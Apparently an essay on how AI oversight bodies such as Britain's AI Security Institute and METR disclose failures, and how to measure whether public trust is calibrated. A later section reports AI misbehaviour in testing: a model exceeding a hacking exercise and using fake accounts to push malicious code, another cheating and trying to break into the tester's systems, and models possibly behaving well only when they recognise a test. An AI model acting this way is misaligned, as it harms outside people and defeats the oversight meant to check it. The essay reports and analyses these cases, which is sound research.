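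The X-ray regulator should still explain how it found the problem, because this helps people judge whether it will find the next one. If its staff discovered the gap by following up on their own approvals, that is a good sign. If they discovered it by luck, or disclosed it because an employee threatened to go to the press, an honest explanation would lower trust, as it should. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may reflect badly on the person confessing.

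In these experiments, it made no difference whether Brian also put things right. This seems to conflict with Kim and Lee's finding about remedial action, but they compared good action with poor action, and a bungled repair may do more harm than saying nothing about repairs.

Self-disclosure can also make a failure attract less attention and seem less serious. Struthers and McMinn review studies in which journalists found a politician's scandal less interesting and less worthy of coverage if the politician had revealed it. Kotowski cites evidence that people think a damaging fact is less bad when they hear it from the person it damages. Politicians would welcome both effects, but a regulator trying to reach patients who need another scan wants the press to cover the failure and the patients to take it seriously.

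Wang and Guan (2023), in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that transparency slightly increased trust in government, with an average effect size of 0.13. The gain was smaller for transparency about how governments make decisions, and it varied with how much they disclosed and how favourable the information was. The average is a poor guide to the effect of admitting a failure, because transparency includes many other kinds of disclosure. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that information about public bodies' performance had stronger effects when it came from third parties and when it was good news. An oversight body might therefore do best to let outside auditors report its successes and to announce its failures itself.

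### Experiments with AI

Recent experiments on AI mostly concern whether people admit to using it. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that trust fell every time someone disclosed using AI, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. Their paper, *The transparency dilemma*, adds that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. People seem to hold AI use against the user even though it is not a failure, so these experiments resemble those on mildly embarrassing secrets.

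In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues applied the idea to a public body, the CDC. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four CDC health messages, on subjects such as antibiotics and hearing loss. Some participants saw a label on each message saying that AI had generated or edited it. Others learned only after reading all four messages that AI had generated them. The rest either read nothing about AI or read that the CDC had not used it.

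Early disclosure made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information in them. Late disclosure harmed trust in the CDC more and made the agency look less transparent. According to the paper's abstract, early disclosure preserved the CDC's credibility, but according to its introduction, credibility fell, though by less than with late disclosure. Participants who were told nothing about AI did not suspect it, and they had no reason to, because the messages were real CDC posts that, as far as the researchers knew, people had written.

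De Freitas (2025) reports in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that when one AI system fails, people lose trust in others, much as Morrison and White's depositors lose trust in a second bank. He also finds that people blame a company more if it had overstated what its AI could do, which fits Batteux and colleagues' result about the overconfident official.

### Failures that stay hidden

Most studies of self-disclosure compare a firm that confesses with one that somebody else exposes. But an official tempted to keep quiet hopes that nobody will ever find out. Some studies, including the first experiments on the subject, also cover that possibility. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave 257 students one of three versions of an assault trial, and 148 students one of three versions of a negligence trial. In one version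 the damaging evidence was absent, in another the opposing side raised it, and in the third the side it damaged raised it first. Raising it first significantly reduced its impact. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, later found that raising the evidence first works on mock jurors even if nobody plays it down.

Confession reduced the damage in these studies but usually did not remove it. Kotowski's review of courtroom and political experiments found that speakers were often most persuasive when the damaging fact never came out, less so when they revealed it themselves, and least of all when someone else did.

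The review also mentions an exception. In a study by Zablocki, 70% of participants agreed to a date with a woman if she told them that she had a sexually transmitted disease, compared with 60% if they never found out and 50% if they discovered it some other way. Struthers and McMinn note that the sample was too small for these differences to be statistically significant. They also describe a study by Law in which participants found a man with HIV far more desirable if they never learned of his condition. If they did learn of it, who told them made no significant difference.

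The ratings of Brian show how much depends on the missing comparison. His trustworthiness was 3.76 if the committee exposed him and 4.75 if he confessed, but no group of students rated a Brian whose secret was safe. Suppose they would have given him 7. Then silence leaves him with more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above

(7 − 4.75) / (7 − 3.76) = 0.69.

If they would have given him 5, the threshold falls to 0.20. The experiment is compatible with either figure, so it shows that confessing is better than getting caught, but doesn't show that it is better than keeping quiet. In the earlier rule for when silence is the better choice, these studies measure L but not G. Explaining the confession strengthens the case for confessing. Brian was rated 5.63 when he explained why he confessed, which lowers the threshold from 0.69 to 0.42.

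The experiments may also understate how much trust a firm loses when it is caught hiding a failure. Participants usually learn about the failure from an outsider without hearing that the firm knew about it and decided to hide it. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues point out that this leaves people unsure why the person had not come forward. People would probably react much more strongly to a memo proving a cover-up. Long and colleagues come closer to testing this, because their late-disclosure group learned that the CDC had not told them at the start that it used AI. But people are likely to forgive a hidden use of AI more easily than a hidden fault that delayed their cancer treatment.

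Field studies cannot easily provide the missing figure, because researchers can only study failures that somebody has found. The public may never learn of some AI failures. As *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. An authority that receives such a report and says nothing may run little risk of exposure.

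People are also bad at noticing omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people judge an AI system's flawed explanations of its own reasoning. When the flaw was an omission, participants missed it and still reported high trust or agreement in 35% to 42% of cases. When the explanation contradicted itself or included made-up content, they did so in only 9% to 14%. If people read official reports in the same way, an official who misleads them is less likely to be caught for leaving something out than for making a false statement.

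The evidence therefore does not support promising an oversight body that disclosure will always increase trust. Disclosure can be worthwhile for other reasons, such as getting patients the second scan they need or changing how firms behave. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed their systems' error gaps after an independent audit made the gaps public.

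### Damage or correction

A true announcement can correct some people's excessive trust but also reduce trust that was justified. In the earlier example, doctors who rely on the X-ray software find 95% of tumours in ordinary lungs and 60% in scarred ones. Suppose patients had assumed 95% for everyone. If the regulator says the problem is confined to scarred lungs, people can lower that estimate and leave the other alone. If it announces only "concerns about accuracy", and everyone now guesses 70%, the estimate for scarred lungs improves from 35 points too high to 10. But the estimate for ordinary lungs, which was correct, is now 25 points too low. Since nine tumours in ten are in ordinary lungs, the announcement has made people's beliefs less accurate on average, even though it was true.

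People rarely adjust their trust in an adviser to match its accuracy without help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants matched their reliance to the quality of the advice only if the researchers told them the right answers. Without that information, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. If AI software reads a patient's scan as clear, she may not learn for years whether it was right, so she needs someone else to tell her how often the software is wrong.

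Learning about a chatbot's errors lowers some people's trust but not others'. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users of AI chatbots about hallucinations, false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Of the participants, 49% said that knowing about hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. One participant now used ChatGPT "only as a supporting tool", which sounds like a correction. Another, who learned of the problem from the survey, wondered about giving up ChatGPT. The 49% could include people who had always allowed for errors and people who ignored what they learned, so the percentages don't show how many participants ended up with an accurate view of the chatbots' reliability.

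The other experiments are easier to interpret if we ask whether each change in trust was damage or a correction. The CDC's health messages were equally good with and without the AI label, so the credibility lost after early disclosure was damage. The official who was too sure of the 60% figure deserved to lose more trust than the one who gave a range. The CDC's new text on autism gave readers good reason to trust the agency less, but not to avoid vaccines. In Petersen and colleagues' experiments, whether the lower willingness to get vaccinated was a mistake depends on how the vaccine's drawbacks compared with the danger of the disease.

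Gains in trust can be mistaken too. Brian's confession is evidence of his honesty, so it was reasonable for students to rate him as more trustworthy. But his expertise rating also rose, even though the confession is much weaker evidence of expertise, since he had done the same thing in every version. If a good confession makes people think the X-ray regulator is more competent, they may rely too much on the eleven other products it approved with the same kind of test.

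## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

To tell whether an announcement has corrected the public's trust or damaged it, researchers need a figure for trust, a figure for performance and a way of comparing them. The simplest comparison is the calibration error:

calibration error = the average of |T − W| over all the bodies

T is the public's estimate of the chance that a body does its job in a given case, and W is the body's measured success rate. The vertical bars mean the gap is positive whether people trust the body too much or too little.

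Suppose three oversight bodies succeed at rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and people trust each of them at 0.6. The gaps are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the calibration error is 0.20. The government could run a campaign that raises trust in all three to 0.8. Or it could publish each body's record, which changes trust to, say, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Trust in the three bodies | Average trust | Calibration error |
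| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| After the campaign | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| After publishing the records | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

A minister with a target for average confidence would reward the campaign, although it made people's beliefs less accurate. He or she would also think that publishing the records had achieved nothing, because average trust did not change. If people trust all three bodies equally, their error is at least 0.20 at any level of trust, so they can do better only by telling the bodies apart.

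The formula has two weaknesses. Average trust can look right when half the public trust a body too much and half too little, so researchers should calculate the gap for each person before averaging. The error can also fall because a body gets worse. If the best of the three bodies declined from 0.9 to 0.6 while people kept trusting it at 0.6, the error at the start would drop from 0.20 to 0.10. Anyone who publishes the calibration error should therefore publish W alongside it.

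Disagreement alone can show that some trust is miscalibrated. In *Artificial intelligence*, a report on British attitudes, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that people's political orientation shapes how they see AI. Suppose half the public trust a regulator at 0.7 and the other half, for political reasons, at 0.4. The average gap between a person's trust and the regulator's trustworthiness, W, is then at least 0.15, because no value of W is close to both levels of trust. This doesn't hold if the regulator serves one group better than the other.

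### What the surveys ask

The large survey that comes closest to measuring T is the 2025 trust survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It covered 33 members and five applicants, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). The national samples are fairly large, with 2,004 people in New Zealand's, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026).

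The survey asked people how likely it was that, if new technologies such as AI became available, their national government would "regulate them appropriately to help business and citizens use them responsibly". People answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted 6 or more as "likely". The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that an average of 42% of people across member countries answered "likely", with 26% in Latvia and 60% in Switzerland.

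The 42% is the share of people who answered 6 or higher out of 10, so it can't be read as a T of 0.42. If they all answered 6 and everyone else answered 0, the average would be 2.5. If they all answered 10 and everyone else answered 5, it would be 7.1. The OECD could settle this by publishing the average, but the question would still not specify a regulator or a test of success. People may take regulating "appropriately" to mean anything from banning dangerous systems to leaving companies alone.

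National differences are also hard to interpret. The EU's AI Act applies in both Latvia and Finland, but 56% of Finns thought good regulation was likely, more than twice the Latvian share. Finland may enforce rules better, or Finns may just have a higher opinion of their government. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* reports that a majority expected their government to be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, so people don't rate it the same on everything. But answers about government may not apply to a regulator, because people tend to trust the civil service and the courts considerably more than the national government.

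The OECD's own analysis compares perceptions with other perceptions. Its survey asked people whether they expected government use of AI to achieve six outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment. Those who thought new technology would be regulated well expected, on average, 0.75 more of these outcomes than otherwise similar people. Optimism about regulation thus goes with optimism about government use of AI, but both could be mistaken. The OECD fairly describes its survey as a complement to objective measures of performance.

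The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, taken in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore was highest at 81%, Great Britain had 39% and the United States was lowest at 31%. But the same report cites a Pew survey from that spring in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively". A US agency with a target of 40% would have met it in the Pew survey but not in the Ipsos poll. The polls differed in both sample and wording, so we can't say how much of the 13-point difference the wording explains.

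Comparisons between institutions can mislead too. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 54% of people trust governments to regulate AI and 48% trust that companies using AI will keep their data safe. It concludes that people are more likely to trust governments than businesses on AI. But regulating AI and protecting data are different tasks, so the figures don't show whether people trust governments or companies more.

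In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, has asked mainly what rules people want. In October and November 2024, it and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel. Ada Lovelace's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% two years before. Its *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 88% think it important that the government or regulators can stop the use of a product that risks serious harm.

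The institute polled another 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Parker, the institute's associate director, argues that making sure AI is safe before it goes on sale is the faster way to public confidence. The 84% figure reflects an expectation about how the government will behave, but it measures how many people are worried, not how likely they think the government is to favour the sector. The 89% figure doesn't measure expectations, because someone can want independent regulation without expecting to get it.

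Politicians may still judge success by such polls. The Ada Lovelace Institute quotes Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, telling Parliament in January 2025 that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence". By that measure, new laws that made 72% of people more comfortable would look successful even if nobody enforced them.

None of these surveys measures calibration, because none compares people's expectations with a record of what happened. Singaporeans and Americans could both be right about their governments, or both wrong. Researchers could learn more by naming a regulator and asking people, "Of every 100 AI systems it approves, how many will turn out to have a serious fault within two years?" Two years later, they could compare the answers with the actual count.

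### Estimating a body's performance

Somebody has to produce that count, and decide which success rate to use. Suppose a regulator reviews 200 AI systems, of which 20 are dangerous. It rejects 12 of the dangerous ones and approves the other 8. It also rejects 18 of the 180 safe ones. These invented results give five different values of W:

| Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Reaching the right verdict | 174 of 200 (87%) |
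| Rejecting dangerous systems | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Approving safe systems | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| Being right when it approves | 162 of 170 (95%) |
| Being right when it rejects | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The overall rate of right verdicts is the worst measure to use, because a regulator that approved everything would score 90% on it, higher than this one, while stopping no dangerous systems. A patient deciding whether to accept an approved system needs to know how often approved systems are safe (95%), and a legislator wondering whether the regulator catches enough dangerous systems needs to know what share it catches (60%). If a survey asks about one of these tasks and researchers compare the answers with the success rate for another, the calibration error is meaningless.

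The regulator doesn't know about the eight dangerous systems it missed. It will learn about some when they injure people. An independent laboratory could find others sooner by retesting a random sample of approved systems. Researchers could also check whether the regulator had already rejected the systems that outsiders independently found to be dangerous. If it had rejected six out of ten, it probably catches somewhere near 60% of dangerous systems, though with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

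This method assumes that the outsiders don't miss the same faults as the regulator. In the X-ray case, the regulator's test included hardly any patients with scarred lungs. An outside laboratory that used the same scans would miss the same fault, and the regulator's record would look better than it was.

False alarms are hard to detect for a different reason. Hospitals never use a rejected system, so nobody learns whether it would have been safe unless another country approves it or the regulator lets outsiders test it. Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators such as METR do not approve or reject systems, but when they report that a model has a dangerous ability, another laboratory can try to repeat the finding. Repeating evaluations exposes false alarms better than missed dangers, because laboratories seldom try to repeat an evaluation that found no danger.

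Bodies that publish forecasts can build a record more openly, provided that each forecast has a date, a probability and a clear test. Over many forecasts, events that a body gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time, and scoring rules can turn the record into a single score. A claim such as "AI poses serious risks" can't be included, because no event would prove it wrong. Stanford HAI reports suitable forecasts from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The typical expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the typical member of the public expects 10%, and in 2030 someone can check which was closer. But good forecasters may be poor inspectors, so a forecasting record covers only part of W for a body that also tests systems.

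Accident counts can't show on their own whether oversight is working, though they look like an easier measure. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards covered by the media recorded 599 in January 2026, including 115 that concerned government, security and defence, and the totals have been rising steadily. The rise could mean that oversight is getting worse, that people are using more AI, or that journalists are paying more attention. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how many systems were in use. A regulator that forced companies to disclose more faults could also make its own record look worse.

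Even when cases are counted fairly, chance affects the measured calibration error. Suppose a body succeeds 80% of the time and people trust it at exactly 0.8. If researchers estimate its success rate from 20 cases, they will find an average gap of about 0.07 between trust and the estimated rate by chance. That is as large as the error that remained in the earlier example after the government published the records, so small differences in calibration error mean little without several hundred cases.

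### Disasters too rare to count

There may be no cases of the disasters people most want an AI oversight body to prevent. Ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't rule out even a constant risk of 25% a year at the usual 95% confidence level, because there would still be a 5.6% chance of ten such years. Ruling out a risk of 1% a year would take 299 years without a catastrophe, and neither the technology nor the regulator could change in that time.

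When catastrophes are rare, a clean record is only weak evidence that a regulator is good. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year under a good regulator and 1% under a poor one, and people initially think the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that the regulator is good from 50% to only 52%, while a catastrophe in the first year would cut it to 9%. A public that followed the evidence would barely change its trust for decades, then withdraw most of it after one catastrophe, sometimes from a good regulator that had been unlucky.

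A warning that prevents a disaster looks like a false alarm in the record. Forecasters can allow for this by predicting what would happen if nobody acted, but if people do act, there is no outcome to check that prediction against.

One partial solution is to test the regulator. An auditor could submit systems with planted faults and count how many faults the regulator finds. If it finds 24 out of 30, its success rate is 80%, with a confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. But the auditor can plant only faults that someone has already thought of, so a regulator that finds these may still miss a new kind. Near misses also provide evidence, since they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

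Breaking the regulator's work into steps also helps. Suppose the regulator detects 90% of dangerous faults, reports 95% of those it detects, and persuades developers to repair 80% of those it reports. It then prevents 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68%, of the harm from such faults. Ordinary faults are common enough to measure the success rate at each step. But the result applies to catastrophic faults only if the regulator handles them equally well, and they may be harder to detect and developers may have stronger reasons to deny them. Any estimate of W for catastrophes should therefore be a wide range, and a member of the public who answers "don't know" may be better calibrated than one who gives a confident figure.

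### Whether the public has to judge

If specialists find this hard, it may seem unreasonable to expect it of everyone else. Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM argue in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that the public cannot judge individual AI systems and should not have to. They criticise research that assumes a person studies a particular system, decides whether the risk is worth taking, and then uses it or doesn't.

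They think this account fails for the public at every stage. People lack the expertise to assess one system, let alone the growing number that affect them. They can't weigh risks they don't understand. And they rarely choose, because they are "subject to AI" rather than users of it, often without knowing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey supports the last point. Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, although 59% were concerned about it once the survey raised the subject.

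Knowles and Richards conclude that "members of the public do not need to trust individual AIs at all". People instead need expert auditors, with the power to enforce rules, to vouch that AI is trustworthy. Developers would write documentation of their systems for these auditors and not for the public, who could make little use of it. Knowles and Richards even think explaining to the public how a system works can reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check the system themselves.

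Much of this is compatible with measuring calibration. For the formula, people need to judge only a few oversight bodies, not thousands of systems, and a patient can know that a regulator catches six dangerous products in ten without knowing how any of them works. But most people can't assess a regulator's technical work either. Knowles and Richards also believe that the public can relate to AI only as an abstraction, a single institution that includes the developers, the rules and the enforcers. If so, people will trust good and bad bodies equally, and the calibration error in the example of the three bodies cannot fall below 0.20.

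Relying on an auditor's approval is risky because a careless auditor can give it too. Knowles and Richards encourage companies to display certificates, provided that there is a genuine audit behind them, but a patient looking at the certificate can't tell whether there was one. They hope that the effort to earn trust will make institutions more trustworthy. It might, if people can recognise which institutions deserve trust. If people can't, the easiest way for an institution to gain trust is to display more certificates, whether or not it 
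becomes more trustworthy.

People who can't assess an oversight body themselves can rely on journalists, courts, auditors and independent experts whose own reliability someone can check. Suppose people think a regulator is equally likely to be good or bad, and an auditor then passes it. If the auditor passes 90% of good regulators and 10% of bad ones, the probability that this one is good rises to 90%. If the auditor instead passes 80% of bad ones, it rises only to 53%. The public doesn't have to understand the audit, but somebody has to publish how often the auditor has passed bodies that later failed.

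Other intermediaries leave records too. Higher courts overturn some judgments, newspapers print corrections, and experts make forecasts that turn out right or wrong. Knowles and Richards propose several additions to these records. They want members of the public and their advocates to be able to sue, and institutions to admit publicly when they have found and withdrawn a harmful system. They also want something like case law, a collection of decisions on whether particular systems were trustworthy. They note that people trust power more when other parts of the system can check it.

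Intermediaries can all fail together. The OECD cites the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system showed money missing and prosecutors wrongly charged hundreds of people who ran local branches. The system was not AI, but courts accepted its figures and convicted many of those charged, so anyone who relied on the courts would also have been misled.

How much protection several intermediaries offer depends on whether their errors are independent. If a journalist, an auditor and an academic are each wrong about a regulator 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only 0.8% of cases. If all three rely on the regulator's own account of its tests, they may all be wrong in the same 20% of cases, and their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than the opinion of one.

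## What AI oversight bodies say in public about risk and failure

To show that an oversight body understated a risk, you need to compare what its staff knew with what they told the public. Outsiders usually see only what an AI oversight body publishes. They learn what else the staff knew in a few cases, such as when there is an accident during testing or when a report has both a public and a private version.

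### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much that a body trying to protect public confidence would have kept quiet. In December 2026 it reported that advanced AI models are becoming harder to monitor. An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, draws on interviews with 25 experts to consider how oversight could get worse as the models improve. These findings should lower people's confidence in anyone who oversees AI, including AISI.

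The institute has also disclosed failures in its own testing. On 4 August 2026 it reported an incident involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later examined the incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and AISI had given it internet access, as it usually did in such tests. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard.

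AISI deserves some credit for this disclosure, but perhaps not much. Under the earlier rule for when a body benefits from silence, one that cares only about confidence will still admit a failure that is likely to come out. This failure had affected people outside the institute. Such incidents were also in the news, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face the month before.

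A smaller admission is better evidence of candour, because few outsiders could have discovered the mistake. In a study of how often models cheat in its tests, AISI describes a hacking test that no model could solve because its staff had set it up wrongly. One model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, setting off a security alert. AISI reported no damage and no leak. It presented the incident as an example of model misbehaviour and mentioned its own error only in passing. It also warned that its counts of cheating were lower bounds, because its monitor might have missed some cases.

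AISI has also disagreed in public with Anthropic, a company whose cooperation it needs. In October 2026 the two published separate analyses of the August incident on the same day. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If newer models behave well only because they recognise a test, good test results are weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

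### From the institute to the government

The government's own statements about AISI's work have been more cheerful. AISI published its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, after testing more than 30 systems over two years. It gave the "extraordinary pace of development" as a reason for publishing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation", which is an aim about accuracy rather than confidence. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government admits that testers could get round the safeguards of every system, but adds in the same sentence that "huge strides are being made".

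The release supports this by reporting that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. If ten minutes became 400, a casual attacker might give up, but a determined criminal would still succeed within seven hours. The government disclosed the risk by publishing both the "huge strides" in the effort an attack takes and the finding that attacks still worked on "every system". But it chose the more hopeful finding as its conclusion.

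The report also leaves out results for individual companies. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that AISI presented aggregated results to illustrate trends. According to the government's release, protection varies across companies, but a hospital can't tell from an aggregate which company to avoid. People who have only the aggregate have to trust every developer about equally, which kept the calibration error at 0.20 or more in the earlier example of three bodies. AISI could have good reasons for aggregating. Naming the weakest safeguards might show attackers where to start and make developers less willing to hand over their models.

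Developers can refuse to submit their models for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. This was five weeks after AISI published its report on Mythos 5. Nothing shows that the two events were connected, and the company and the institute were publishing side by side again by October. But an official deciding how bluntly to write the next report would notice that the refusal came after the last one.

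On 3 December, Chris Elmore answered a written question in the House of Commons for the Foreign Office. Elmore said in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) that AISI had strong relationships with Anthropic and other developers and was still testing "the world's most capable models" before their release, but did not mention the refusal in September. Someone who read only this answer would probably conclude that all of Anthropic's new models go through AISI before release. The answer may still be true, since Elmore didn't say that AISI tests every model, and Anthropic may have resumed submitting its models by then. The MP's question was also on a different subject, talks with the United States about pausing AI development. Even so, this is the closest the British government comes, in these cases, to the pattern of the BSE years, when ministers gave the public a more comforting account than their officials'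 advice supported.

### The European and American government bodies

The same comparison is harder to make for the EU's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the Office may have unpublished information about failures. Outsiders can't tell whether its public statements match that information. The same problem applies to CAISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers and doesn't publish all its results. A lack of scandals would not settle the matter, because successful concealment would also prevent them. Outsiders therefore have no good basis for accusing either body of understating risk or for clearing it.

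### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The private evaluator METR is easier to judge, because it has reviewed documents whose authors wanted a favourable verdict. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR wrote an updated review and published it with the original and a list of the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

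METR's next review covered Anthropic's August report. In that report, Anthropic argued that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

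These judgements are compatible because METR's agreement rested mainly on what the models could not yet do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Treat the risk as the chance that a model is misaligned multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. These are invented figures:

| | Chance a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | Risk if the chance of misalignment is 1% | Risk if it is 100% |
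| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's model | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| A more capable successor | 20% | 0.2% | 20% |

METR agreed that the risk from the current model is low, and published the reason not to rely on that conclusion for long. An evaluator can say the risk is low while knowing almost nothing about whether the current model is misaligned, but the same ignorance about its successor would leave the risk anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. A press officer who quoted only METR's agreement would therefore be giving the public a reassurance that could stop being true with the next release.

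Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this at the top of the review, and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that its comments had led only to minor changes and no new conclusions. They also disclosed that the review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included some examples missing from the public one. METR couldn't show readers these examples, but it did say that they made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

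A different part of the August report shows how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public read that AI was making it significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

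METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it was too certain as an account of what the company knew, because it left out the real possibility that the R&D speed-up had already passed the threshold. This fits the definition of understating risk, though here the developer understated it and the oversight body pointed that out.

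METR has also reported its own failures. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit with AI providers. In May, attackers had tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near misses and believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive. The disclosure came five months after the theft, following an investigation, but outsiders would probably never have learned of either incident otherwise. An evaluator that keeps developers' secrets also has a strong reason not to reveal a gap in its own security, so the disclosure is good evidence of candour by the test used on AISI's admissions.

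### Candid but uncheckable

In November METR published its most ambitious assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on computing power, staffing, test scores and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

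METR openly said that its estimate was uncertain and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Its main measure, a combined score on many benchmarks, had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, and it offered two explanations for the gap without choosing the more convenient one.

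According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions, so readers can't see it. METR could state those conclusions freely, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

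METR can tell the public candidly what it believes and how sure it is, but the public can check those judgements only if someone else can look at the same evidence and perhaps reach another conclusion. Such checks matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Some invented numbers show how much difference checking makes. Suppose that you think there is an 80% chance that an evaluator is careful. Careful evaluators get an assessment like this right 90% of the time, and careless ones 50%. Before anyone checks it, the chance that the assessment is right is

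(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82.

Now suppose that outside experts can examine the evidence. They would find four out of five mistakes and never raise a false objection. If they find nothing wrong, the chance that the assessment is right rises to

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.2) = 0.96.

When the evidence is redacted, a reader's confidence stays at 82%, however honest the evaluator is. A well-calibrated public would trust METR's estimate less than METR does, even if no one had misled the public.

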